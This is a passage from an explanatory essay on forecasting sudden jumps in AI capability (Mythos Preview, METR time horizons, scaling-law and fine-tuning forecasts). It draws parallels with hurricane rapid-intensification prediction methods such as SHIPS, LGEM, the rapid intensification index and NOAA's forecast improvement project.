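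A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different result. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and compared Mythos Preview with a straight line through the results since early 2025. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

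One reason for the difference is that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early results came from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. *How good is Mythos?* found the model almost exactly on trend on Microsoft's test, but that test had used the early checkpoint. *How good is Mythos?* also reported that no model had completed the harder of two simulated-network exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute has since reported that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

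The other reason is that several of the tests were nearly saturated. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this small gap as its best evidence against a large jump, assuming there was plenty of room above both scores. Epoch AI disagrees. It found that about 5% of the tasks were too vague to solve reliably, and suspects that the highest achievable score is even lower than that implies. Anthropic recommended CyberGym over older tests in April, but called it saturated in its July system card for Claude Opus 5 and stopped using it.

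The comparison depends heavily on the assumed maximum score. On the S-shaped curve behind the capabilities index, scores of 81.8% and 83.1% represent a tiny difference in ability if the maximum is 100%. If the maximum were 85%, the difference would be about six times as large, because both models would be near the top of the curve.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which higher scores were still possible. The early comparisons could not have used their results. Mythos Preview therefore counts as a large jump on this index. The evidence is better than it was in May, but the result relies heavily on a few recent tests and could change as more models are tested on them.

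| Measure | Baseline | Months ahead | Range | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Earlier Claude models | 5.1 | about 3 to 9 | Yes |
| Public index, Epoch AI's benchmarks | All companies | 1 | −1 to 3.7 | No |
| Public index, altered benchmarks | All companies | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 | No |
| Combined cyber tests, May | Earlier record scores | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 | No |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, June | Trend since early 2025 | 7 | 3 to 13 | Yes, large |

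The index mostly measures how well models can exploit known flaws. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding new ones, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organizations had reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort, so these counts can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump at finding flaws. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that had already been checked with other AI tools.

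### A step or a steeper slope?

Even if Mythos Preview was a jump, forecasters needed to know whether later models would keep improving at a faster rate. The first clue was Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old line, or less than a month ahead of it. Opus 4.8 was also on the line.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. Mythos was a new tier of model, larger than Opus. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it may have been about five times as large. A company that increases its training compute unusually fast gets some future progress early but can't keep increasing compute at that rate.

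Mythos 5's score also supports the idea of a single step. The model came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview was announced, and scored 161.3 to Mythos Preview's 158.9. That gain of 2.4 points is almost exactly what the old line predicts for two months. If the steep slope after Opus 4.6 had continued, the gain would have been more than 11 points.

Anthropic recalculates every model's score when it adds new data, so scores from different system cards should not be compared directly:

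| Model | Announced (2026) | Score in June or July | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | | 162.0 |

Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between the two calculations, although the model had not changed. That equals about a month and a half of progress at the old rate, so a one-month threshold would have been far too sensitive. Comparing Mythos 5's June score with Mythos 5.1's September score would also have shown a gain of only 0.7 points, while using the September scores for both gives 2.5. The old trend would have predicted a gain of 3 to 4 points over that period, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

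Anthropic concludes in its September system card that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. In the superconductor record described earlier, by contrast, the jump marked the start of much faster progress. A forecaster therefore has to redraw the line after a jump like Mythos Preview. Otherwise Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would also count as jumps, and the same step would appear in the record four times.

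The size explanation has become less convincing since July, because Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 despite belonging to the smaller tier. If size alone had raised the Mythos models' scores, Opus 5 should have stayed near the old line with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic credits the gains in Mythos Preview to particular advances by its human researchers, and some of those advances may have worked in smaller models too. The company doesn't interpret Opus 5 as a further acceleration, but says the evidence is not conclusive.

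Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls it moderately more capable than the previous version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first among 74 models, with 65 points on its own index. Epoch AI's November comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's benchmark index. To test whether a model was a jump, we need to know how far its score is from a trend line on the same scale. Rankings don't give that distance, because a model takes first place whether it beats the record by half a point or by ten.

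### Time horizons reach their ceiling

Time horizons provided an independent check until early 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months among models released since 2024, about half the 207-day doubling time in the original study. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

Whether Opus 4.6 was itself a jump depends on which of these trends is the baseline. GPT-5 had come out six months earlier with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would have raised the record to about 4.2 hours by February, which puts Opus 4.6 about ten months ahead of trend. Doubling every 3.5 months would have raised it to about 7.5 hours, which puts Opus 4.6 a little over two months ahead. The faster trend was the better-supported baseline by February, and Opus 4.6 narrowly fails the test against it.

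Mythos Preview can't be tested this way, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The same outside analyst tried to work around this by converting the gain on Anthropic's index into time-horizon doublings, and got 87 hours. That estimate is more than five times METR's 16-hour limit, and it depends on the two measures continuing to move together in a range where nobody has checked.

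METR had the same difficulty when it tested Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of additional information from Anthropic.

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier Claude models, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills used in AI research. The model was still below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement. METR added that Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like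 the contest. A model can apparently be above trend in one skill while its overall score stays on trend.

### Leaps on single measures

Some of the most striking results of 2026 come from single tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of environments that humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

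The test can't be applied to this rise, because ARC-AGI-3 is too new to have a year of earlier results, and the first scores were close to zero. But the capabilities index gives a rough estimate of what to expect. At 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading reasoning models, eight months of progress would add about 9 points to the index. On a benchmark with the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, that would raise a score from 1% to only about 6%. So either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope than the original, or models improved at it much faster than they did in general.

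The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. About a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

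The same rough calculation is less conclusive here. Thirteen months of progress at 14 points a year would raise a score from 2.5% to about 36% if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to about 8% if it were as shallow as WeirdML, so Fable 5.2's result could be close to the trend or far above it. A forecaster can't decide from the first and latest scores alone, and would have to fit a line to the best scores in between, leaving out Fable 5.2, and measure how far above the line it landed. It scored twice as high as two other strong models, so it's a good candidate for a jump.

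Mathematics is the clearest case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Solving 32 would have taken more than three decades at the earlier average of less than one a year, and eight years at the pace of the best year. The number of solved problems was therefore at least seven and a half years ahead of either baseline, which counts as a large jump.

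The count doesn't show that the models' underlying ability jumped by the same amount. As in the 50-step example, a gradual improvement in reliability can make many proofs possible at about the same time. The number of solutions also depends on how much computing power developers devote to open problems. Over roughly the same six months, Anthropic's index rose at about its old rate, although it doesn't cover the unreleased models that produced some of the proofs. A forecaster who watched only a general index could easily have missed the most abrupt change of the year.

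## Estimating the chance of a jump from the conditions around it

Anthropic and outside analysts could measure Mythos Preview's lead only once the model existed. A forecaster also wants to know beforehand how likely the next jump is. Hurricane forecasters estimate the chance of rapid intensification by measuring the conditions around a storm and checking how often past storms in similar conditions strengthened rapidly.

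### Predicting a storm's wind from its surroundings

One of the National Hurricane Center's long-standing tools is the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme, or SHIPS. It predicts the change in a storm's wind by adding up the effects of measured conditions:

change in wind = c₀ + c₁ × shear + c₂ × ocean heat + c₃ × (maximum possible wind − current wind) + …

The developers use linear regression to choose the coefficients (c₀, c₁ and so on) that best fit past storms. Strong shear lowers the forecast. A warm ocean raises it, and so does a large gap between the storm's current wind and the strongest wind it could reach. DeMaria (2008), in *A Simplified Dynamical System for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, reports that the 2007 version had 21 predictors and a separate equation for every six hours up to five days ahead, for a total of 420 coefficients.

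In a linear equation, each condition adds or subtracts a fixed number of knots regardless of the other conditions. The equation therefore treats low shear as helping a storm over cold water as much as one over warm water, which is physically wrong. Regression also estimates the average outcome. If a quarter of the storms in certain conditions gain 40 knots and the rest gain 4, the average gain is 13 knots, so the forecast shows modest strengthening and no sign of the dangerous cases. Kaplan and colleagues found that SHIPS never predicted a gain of 30 knots in a day for an Atlantic storm in the 2006 and 2007 seasons.

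DeMaria built a second model, the Logistic Growth Equation Model (LGEM), from an equation that the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst proposed in 1838 for the growth of populations. A small population grows in proportion to its size, then slows as it uses up its resources. DeMaria replaced the population with the storm's wind:

d*V*/d*t* = *κV* − *βV*(*V*/*V*ₘₚᵢ)^*n*

- *V* is the storm's maximum wind, and d*V*/d*t* is how fast it is changing.
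- *V*ₘₚᵢ is the maximum potential intensity, an upper limit on the wind that depends mainly on the temperature of the sea.
- *κ* is the growth rate, which depends on wind shear and on how readily the surrounding air rises to form thunderstorms.
- *β* and *n* are constants, fitted to past storms, that control how strongly the limit holds back growth.

The first term represents the feedback in which stronger wind draws more heat from the sea. The second term is tiny when the wind is far below the limit and grows as the wind approaches it. If conditions stay constant and *κ* is positive, the wind levels off at *V*ₘₚᵢ × (*κ*/*β*)^(1/*n*). If *κ* is zero or negative, the storm weakens.

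Suppose two storms both have 50-knot winds over water that could support 150 knots, with *β* at 0.04 per hour and *n* at 2. Low shear gives the first storm a growth rate of 0.0256 per hour, so its wind rises by about 28 knots in a day and eventually levels off at 120. Stronger shear gives the second a growth rate of 0.01 per hour, so its wind rises by only about 6 knots in a day and eventually levels off at 75.

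DeMaria compared two formulas for estimating that limit. One was fitted to past Atlantic storms and needs only the sea temperature. The other is theoretical and also uses the temperature and moisture of the air. Their results had a correlation of 0.89, but the theoretical formula sometimes gave a limit of zero for actual storms, mostly at high latitudes. DeMaria therefore used the fitted formula and added a few knots for fast-moving storms.

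When DeMaria fitted the constants to Hurricane Frances (2004) alone, the model reproduced almost 15 days of the storm's winds with an average error of 4.2 knots. He chose the constants after the storm and used its actual track and surroundings, so this was a fit to known data rather than a forecast. In the real-time runs of 2006 and 2007, which are a fairer test, LGEM's errors were up to 17% smaller than those of SHIPS. As Brown (2017) explains in *Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting*, SHIPS averages the conditions over the whole forecast period, while LGEM lets them vary. LGEM therefore responds better to a late change in the storm's surroundings, but an error in the predicted track also reduces its accuracy more.

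### The rapid intensification index

Both models produce a single wind speed, while the rapid intensification index uses much of the same information to estimate the probability that a storm will intensify rapidly. The National Hurricane Center first received the index in real time in 2001, according to Kaplan and DeMaria (2008) in *A revised rapid intensification index for the Atlantic and E. Pacific basins*. That version compared five conditions with thresholds taken from past cases, counted how many thresholds the storm met, and looked up how often past storms with the same count had intensified rapidly. A storm that barely met a threshold counted the same as one that easily met it.

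Kaplan and colleagues' 2010 version has eight predictors. The table shows their averages for Atlantic cases from 1995 to 2006, using the 30-knot threshold.

| Predictor | Before rapid intensification | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wind gained in the previous 12 hours (knots) | 8 | 3 |
| Wind shear (knots) | 10 | 16 |
| Spreading of air high above the storm (10⁻⁷ per second) | 49 | 26 |
| Humidity of the lower atmosphere (%) | 74 | 69 |
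| Area near the centre with cold, high cloud tops (%) | 80 | 58 |
| Unevenness of cloud-top temperature (°C) | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Gap between current and maximum potential wind (knots) | 77 | 73 |
| Ocean heat content (kJ/cm²) | 55 | 39 |

The calculation first scales every predictor from 0 to 1. Shear of about 3 knots or less scores 1, shear of about 13 knots scores 0.5, and shear of 24 knots or more scores 0. The 3-knot and 24-knot limits are the lowest and highest values at which rapid intensification had occurred. If any predictor scores 0, the index gives a probability of zero.

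The researchers then used linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups, in this case the storms that intensified rapidly and those that didn't:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈

Each *s* is a scaled predictor and each *w* is its weight. To turn the total into a probability, the method sorts past cases by their totals and divides them into four groups, each with the same number of rapid intensifications. If the top group contained 40 rapid intensifications and 60 other cases, for example, its probability would be 40%. A new storm's probability is interpolated between those of the groups.

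In the Atlantic, the storm's recent strengthening, wind shear and the spreading of air aloft had at least twice the weight of humidity, ocean heat or how far the storm was below its maximum possible intensity. Shear mattered less in the eastern Pacific, probably because it is usually low there and varies little. An essential condition can get a small weight if it is nearly always present, because it then does little to distinguish storms that intensify rapidly from those that don't.

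The overall chance of a 30-knot gain in the Atlantic sample was 7.3%. Across the three thresholds for rapid intensification, the top group's chance was 4 to 10 times the overall rate. The researchers also tested the index on the 2006 and 2007 seasons, using only data from earlier years to build it. When they counted a probability above roughly 20% to 30% as a forecast of rapid intensification in the Atlantic, the hit rate (the share of events forecast) ranged from 15% to 59% across the three thresholds. The index detected more cases than any other tool then in use, including the official forecast, but its false alarm ratio (the share of forecast events that didn't happen) was between 71% and 85%.

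The weights were less useful than they first seemed. On the data used to build the index, the weighted version beat a plain sum of the eight scaled predictors at every threshold. But when the researchers left out one year at a time and tested the index on that year, the plain sum did slightly better in the Atlantic and about equally well in the eastern Pacific. In 2006 and 2007, the plain sum was generally better in the Atlantic and the weighted version in the eastern Pacific. Kaplan and colleagues expected the weights to become more useful as more data accumulated.

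Later researchers have used more information and forecast further ahead. NASA JPL's *A Machine-Learning Assist to Predicting Hurricane Intensity* (2020) describes a model that adds rainfall near the storm's centre, the ice content of its clouds and the temperature of the air flowing out at the top. On storms from 2009 to 2014, its hit rate was 60% higher than the operational model's for wind speed gains of at least 35 miles per hour, and three times as high for gains of at least 40. A model can raise its hit rate by issuing more warnings, so these figures need to be read alongside its false alarms.

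The newest successor uses logistic regression on variables chosen from 55 candidates. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as the capability index. *Predicting hurricane rapid intensification further in advance* (Hosansky, 2026) reports that the model gave useful probabilities up to five days ahead in the Atlantic and three in the eastern Pacific. The model can also show which of a storm's possible tracks would make rapid intensification most likely.

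### Eight times likelier and still unlikely

Suppose rapid intensification follows 5% of forecasts, and an index picks out the most favourable tenth of them, in which the chance is 40%. Out of 1,000 forecasts:

| Conditions | Rapid intensification | No rapid intensification | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Other | 10 | 890 | 1.1% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |

When conditions are favourable, the chance of rapid intensification is 40%, eight times the usual chance. Someone who predicted it every time conditions were favourable would catch 80% of the events, but 60% of those predictions would be wrong. The 40% estimate can be checked only against a long record of such storms, by seeing whether about 40 in every 100 intensified.

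This kind of evidence is safer to apply to the odds than to the probability. The odds here rise from 1:19 (5%) to 2:3 (40%), a factor of about 12.7. If the base rate were 20%, multiplying the probability by eight would give an impossible 160%, while multiplying the odds by 12.7 gives 76%.

Storms that don't intensify rapidly often have favourable conditions too, which is partly why those conditions are not sufficient. Kaplan and colleagues' final sample for the 30-knot threshold contained 155 rapid intensifications and 1,506 other cases. If shear in each group followed a bell curve, it was below 10 knots in about half of the rapid cases and about a quarter of the others. Low shear alone would then imply only about a 17% chance of rapid intensification, since roughly 78 of the low-shear cases were rapid and 370 were not. Combining predictors gives better forecasts, but most predictors describe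 the storm's surroundings, and small differences in its core can decide the outcome. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that better forecasts would probably need more detailed measurements of the core.

Unfavourable conditions don't rule out rapid intensification either. On the morning of 29 September 2016, moderate shear had pushed Tropical Storm Matthew's thunderstorms away from its centre, and the official forecast was that it would still be below hurricane strength 36 hours later. By then it was a category 5 hurricane, with winds that had risen from 70 to 165 miles per hour. Brown, who wrote that forecast, later used it to show how difficult rapid changes are to predict.

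### What might come before a jump in AI?

A similar index for AI would need conditions that forecasters can measure before a model comes out and that make a jump more likely. The cases so far suggest four candidates:

| Candidate predictor | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | Reasoning models began above the old trend and then improved faster | One episode, with several changes at once |
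| Training compute well above trend | Capability rises with compute within a family of models | Nobody has tested whether it predicts jumps |
| Larger tier of model | Mythos Preview | The smaller Opus 5 later scored about the same as Mythos 5 |
| Tasks with automatic checking | Mathematics and programming sped up | WeirdML, which is also automatically scored, did not |

Of the conditions that might precede a jump, a new training method has the best evidence, although Epoch AI could not separate the effect of written reasoning from that of heavier reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that the compute used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning could still be a small part of total compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model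 from China, it used 3.75% as much compute as initial training. A forecaster who tracked only total compute could easily have missed the change in training that mattered.

The evidence on compute concerns ordinary progress rather than jumps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that within each family of models, the main measure of capability rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A company that suddenly uses ten times as much compute as its past trend implies should therefore get a better model than the trend predicts, but whether the improvement would be large enough to count as a jump is conjecture. Compute also grows with most new models, so this growth, like low shear in the eastern Pacific, may be essential yet do little to distinguish a jump from an ordinary release.

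Automatic checking seems to make fast progress possible but doesn't ensure it. Developers also have to train on that kind of task, and they may not have done so for WeirdML. An experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming. The tasks a developer is training on may therefore predict fast progress better than the tasks a computer could check, but outsiders seldom know what a developer is training on.

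Occasional success before training may also predict a jump. Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning largely makes a model use some of its existing strategies more often. If so, a model might improve quickly at a task it already solves once in several hundred attempts. Before training, the Qwen model solved 34% of the problems in BoxNet, a planning task, at least once in 1,024 attempts, but succeeded on only 3.8% of single attempts. Training on mathematics raised the single-attempt rate to 9.9%. The same training lowered the Gemma model's rate, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

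Fitting weights to these predictors would be a mistake at present, because there have been so few jumps. Kaplan and colleagues had 155 rapid intensifications for eight predictors, and their weights still did no better than an unweighted sum on new Atlantic storms. AI forecasters have perhaps two or three jumps in general capability, and Mythos Preview counts as one only against some baselines. Suppose ten candidate predictors have no effect, and each is present before half of all releases. Each would have a one in four chance of being present before both of two jumps, so we should expect two or three of the ten to have a perfect record by luck.

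Even the base rate is uncertain. If two of the past 20 six-month periods contained a jump, the best estimate is 10% per period, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With so little data, a checklist like the 2001 hurricane index would be more suitable than a weighted formula. The forecaster would count the conditions that are present, raise or lower the base rate by judgement, and publish a wide range.

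### Predicting one ability from many models

Forecasting a particular ability may be easier than forecasting jumps in general, because researchers can run experiments on existing models. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves, and looked for a few underlying measures that would account for the scores.

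Three measures accounted for about 97% of the variation. The researchers interpret them as general capability, which accounted for nearly 80% by itself, reasoning and programming. Families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute, but Ruan and colleagues assumed that the same three measures would predict performance on a new task in every family:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *w*₁ × general + *w*₂ × reasoning + *w*₃ × programming + constant

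This works much like SHIPS, but uses benchmark results instead of shear and ocean heat. It has the same S-shaped curve as the capability index. Using many model families fills in the gaps between model sizes that had made some earlier results look abrupt.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because some of the smaller models could already do the sums. The method often predicted where performance would start to rise sharply, based on models that scored only slightly better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were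 much worse.

The method also worked for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a collection of agent tasks, even though both scored more than 10 percentage points higher than any model used in the fit. Programming ability was especially important in the prediction. The best evidence comes from predictions the researchers registered in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate, including for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model used to fit the curves.

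This kind of forecast requires the future model's scores on the standard benchmarks. A forecaster has to estimate those scores from compute, which works best within one model family, or wait until the model has been tested. The method also assumes that the relationship between the three measures and the new task will stay the same. A new training method could change that relationship, and forecasters would most want a warning when that happens.

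### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Ruan and colleagues' method needs at least a few models that can do the task a little. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case where every available model performs at about chance. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss, so weaker models can show the ability. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

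They described performance on a task as flat until the model's loss falls to a threshold, *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score at the flat stage and *A* is the slope afterwards. By fine-tuning small models on different numbers of examples, *D*, the researchers could see how the threshold moved. They fitted the curve

*E* = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *C*

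where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants, and extended it back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, will begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, for four tasks where the ability had already appeared in larger models. They fitted the curves to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable small models step by step to find out how early the predictions would have worked. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming that a developer's training compute quadruples every year.

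| Task | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the best model used | Equivalent warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These are the earliest successful forecasts, and one later attempt on GSM8K narrowly failed. They give much less warning than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, but the method works on abilities that a simple test of current models would not detect.

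They also made a forecast for a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded on these only 0.16% of the time. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta continued to scale up the same models on the same data. They had no model of that size to test the prediction. On the loss scale, the predicted threshold was only about 0.15 beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, could mean a large error in model size.

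The method may work less well for agents. Fine-tuning can teach one narrow task with a few hundred examples, but an agent has to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that a little fine-tuning may not reveal what a larger model could do. They also measured progress by the loss from initial training, so their experiments don't cover abilities that developers add later through reinforcement learning.

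### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues set out to make reinforcement learning as predictable as initial training. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and found that a model's success rate on new problems followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute used so far, *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* at 2, close to the value in some of their runs, a model has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 and 94% at four times *C*ₘᵢ𝒹. Like LGEM, the equation describes growth towards a limit, but researchers have to estimate this limit from the early part of the run.

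In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and predicted its performance up to 100,000 hours. The results followed the prediction closely. A larger model also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours when they extended that curve to 45,000 hours. But these forecasts reached only two or three times as far as the data, while the forecast of GPT-4's loss reached ten thousand times as far.

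The ceiling also depended on details of the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the researchers' final method varied by only about 2 points. Some methods beat others with little compute but fell behind with a lot. A forecaster who extends the curve of one method may therefore predict its gains well but still be surprised when a developer switches to another. The same change in precision made little difference to this model once the researchers had adopted their other improvements, so the effect of one detail can depend on the others.

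Khatri and colleagues mainly checked their forecasts on problems of the same kind as those in training. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on problems less like those in training. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run: Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, and a straight line with no ceiling, plotted against the logarithm of compute. They then continued each run to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

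Predictions were accurate for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning. Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable and both fitted the data well, so the early data weren't enough to tell which run was approaching a ceiling. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve on several tests.

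## Observing and simulating what happens inside

When Kaplan and colleagues called in 2010 for more detailed measurements of storms' cores, the US government had already begun a ten-year effort to collect such measurements and build models that could use them. Intensity forecasts improved over those years, but by much less than the government had planned.

### A ten-year plan

NOAA began planning the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project (HFIP) after the 2005 season, which produced Hurricane Katrina. It set the project up in 2008, and Congress first funded it the following year. Gall, Franklin and colleagues (2013), in *The Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project*, wrote that intensity forecasts had not appreciably improved in the previous two decades. A presentation by NOAA lists what the project was supposed to achieve in ten years:

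| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average track error, one to five days ahead | 50% lower |
| Average intensity error, one to five days ahead | 50% lower |
| Hit rate for rapid intensity changes | 90% at one day, falling to 60% at five days |
| False alarm ratio for rapid intensity changes | 10% at one day, rising to 30% at five days |

According to a presentation by HFIP, the average model error for intensity two days ahead was about 14 knots in 2007, so the goal was about 7 knots. The same presentation says rapid intensification got its own targets because major hurricanes (category 3 and above) caused 80% of all hurricane damage, and 83% of them had intensified rapidly at least once. The target of a 90% hit rate was extremely ambitious, because official forecasts rarely caught rapid intensification.

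The project had about $23 million in the 2011 financial year. Roughly $7 million supported existing government laboratories, $3 million went to computers, and $13 million went to research groups in government and universities. Some of their experimental models needed more computing power than the weather service had for its daily forecasts, so the project ran them on its own machines. Before forecasters could use such a model during a hurricane season, researchers had to test it on several hundred past cases chosen by the National Hurricane Center and show that it improved on existing methods.

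### Measuring the core of a storm

Most direct measurements of a hurricane's core come from aircraft that fly through the eye. The crew drops tubes of instruments that fall by parachute and radio back the pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. An instrument on the aircraft estimates the surface wind from the microwaves that sea foam gives off.

Some of the aircraft also carry a Doppler radar in the tail. It sends out pulses and measures how much raindrops shift the frequency of the echo, which gives the drops' speed towards or away from the aircraft. Each reading covers only one direction, but the radar scans at different angles as the aircraft moves, so researchers can combine the readings into a three-dimensional map of the wind. The map has gaps where there is no rain.

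Crews can't safely fly just above the waves, where the storm takes up its heat and moisture. NOAA has used uncrewed aircraft to take measurements at altitudes too dangerous for crewed ones. More recently, it has collected data from sailing drones that can operate inside a hurricane, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management.

A forecast model needs a starting value for every quantity at every point in the storm, and an aircraft measures only a few quantities along its path. Data assimilation fills in the rest by combining the measurements with a recent forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. For a single quantity, the calculation is:

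new estimate = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

*K* = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the model estimates a storm's wind at 60 knots with a typical error of 15 knots, and an aircraft measures 90 knots with a typical error of 5 knots. The variances are the squares of these errors, 225 and 25, so *K* is 0.9 and the new estimate is 87 knots. If the measurement were as uncertain as the forecast, the new estimate would be 75 knots, halfway between the two.

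The same method can correct quantities that nobody measured. An ensemble Kalman filter runs the model many times and checks which quantities vary together. If runs with 15 knots more wind also tend to have core moisture that is 0.05 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1), then raising the wind estimate by 27 knots also raises the moisture estimate by 0.09. This helps because forecasters have few measurements of core moisture. But the correction can be wrong if the model misrepresents the relationship between wind and moisture, or if a small ensemble produces a misleading one by chance. Gall and colleagues report that the project supported a Pennsylvania State University model that used this filter with airborne radar data.

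Gus Alaka, who directs NOAA's hurricane research division, told Carrier Management that data from reconnaissance can improve hurricane forecasts by 10% to 20%.

### Finer grids

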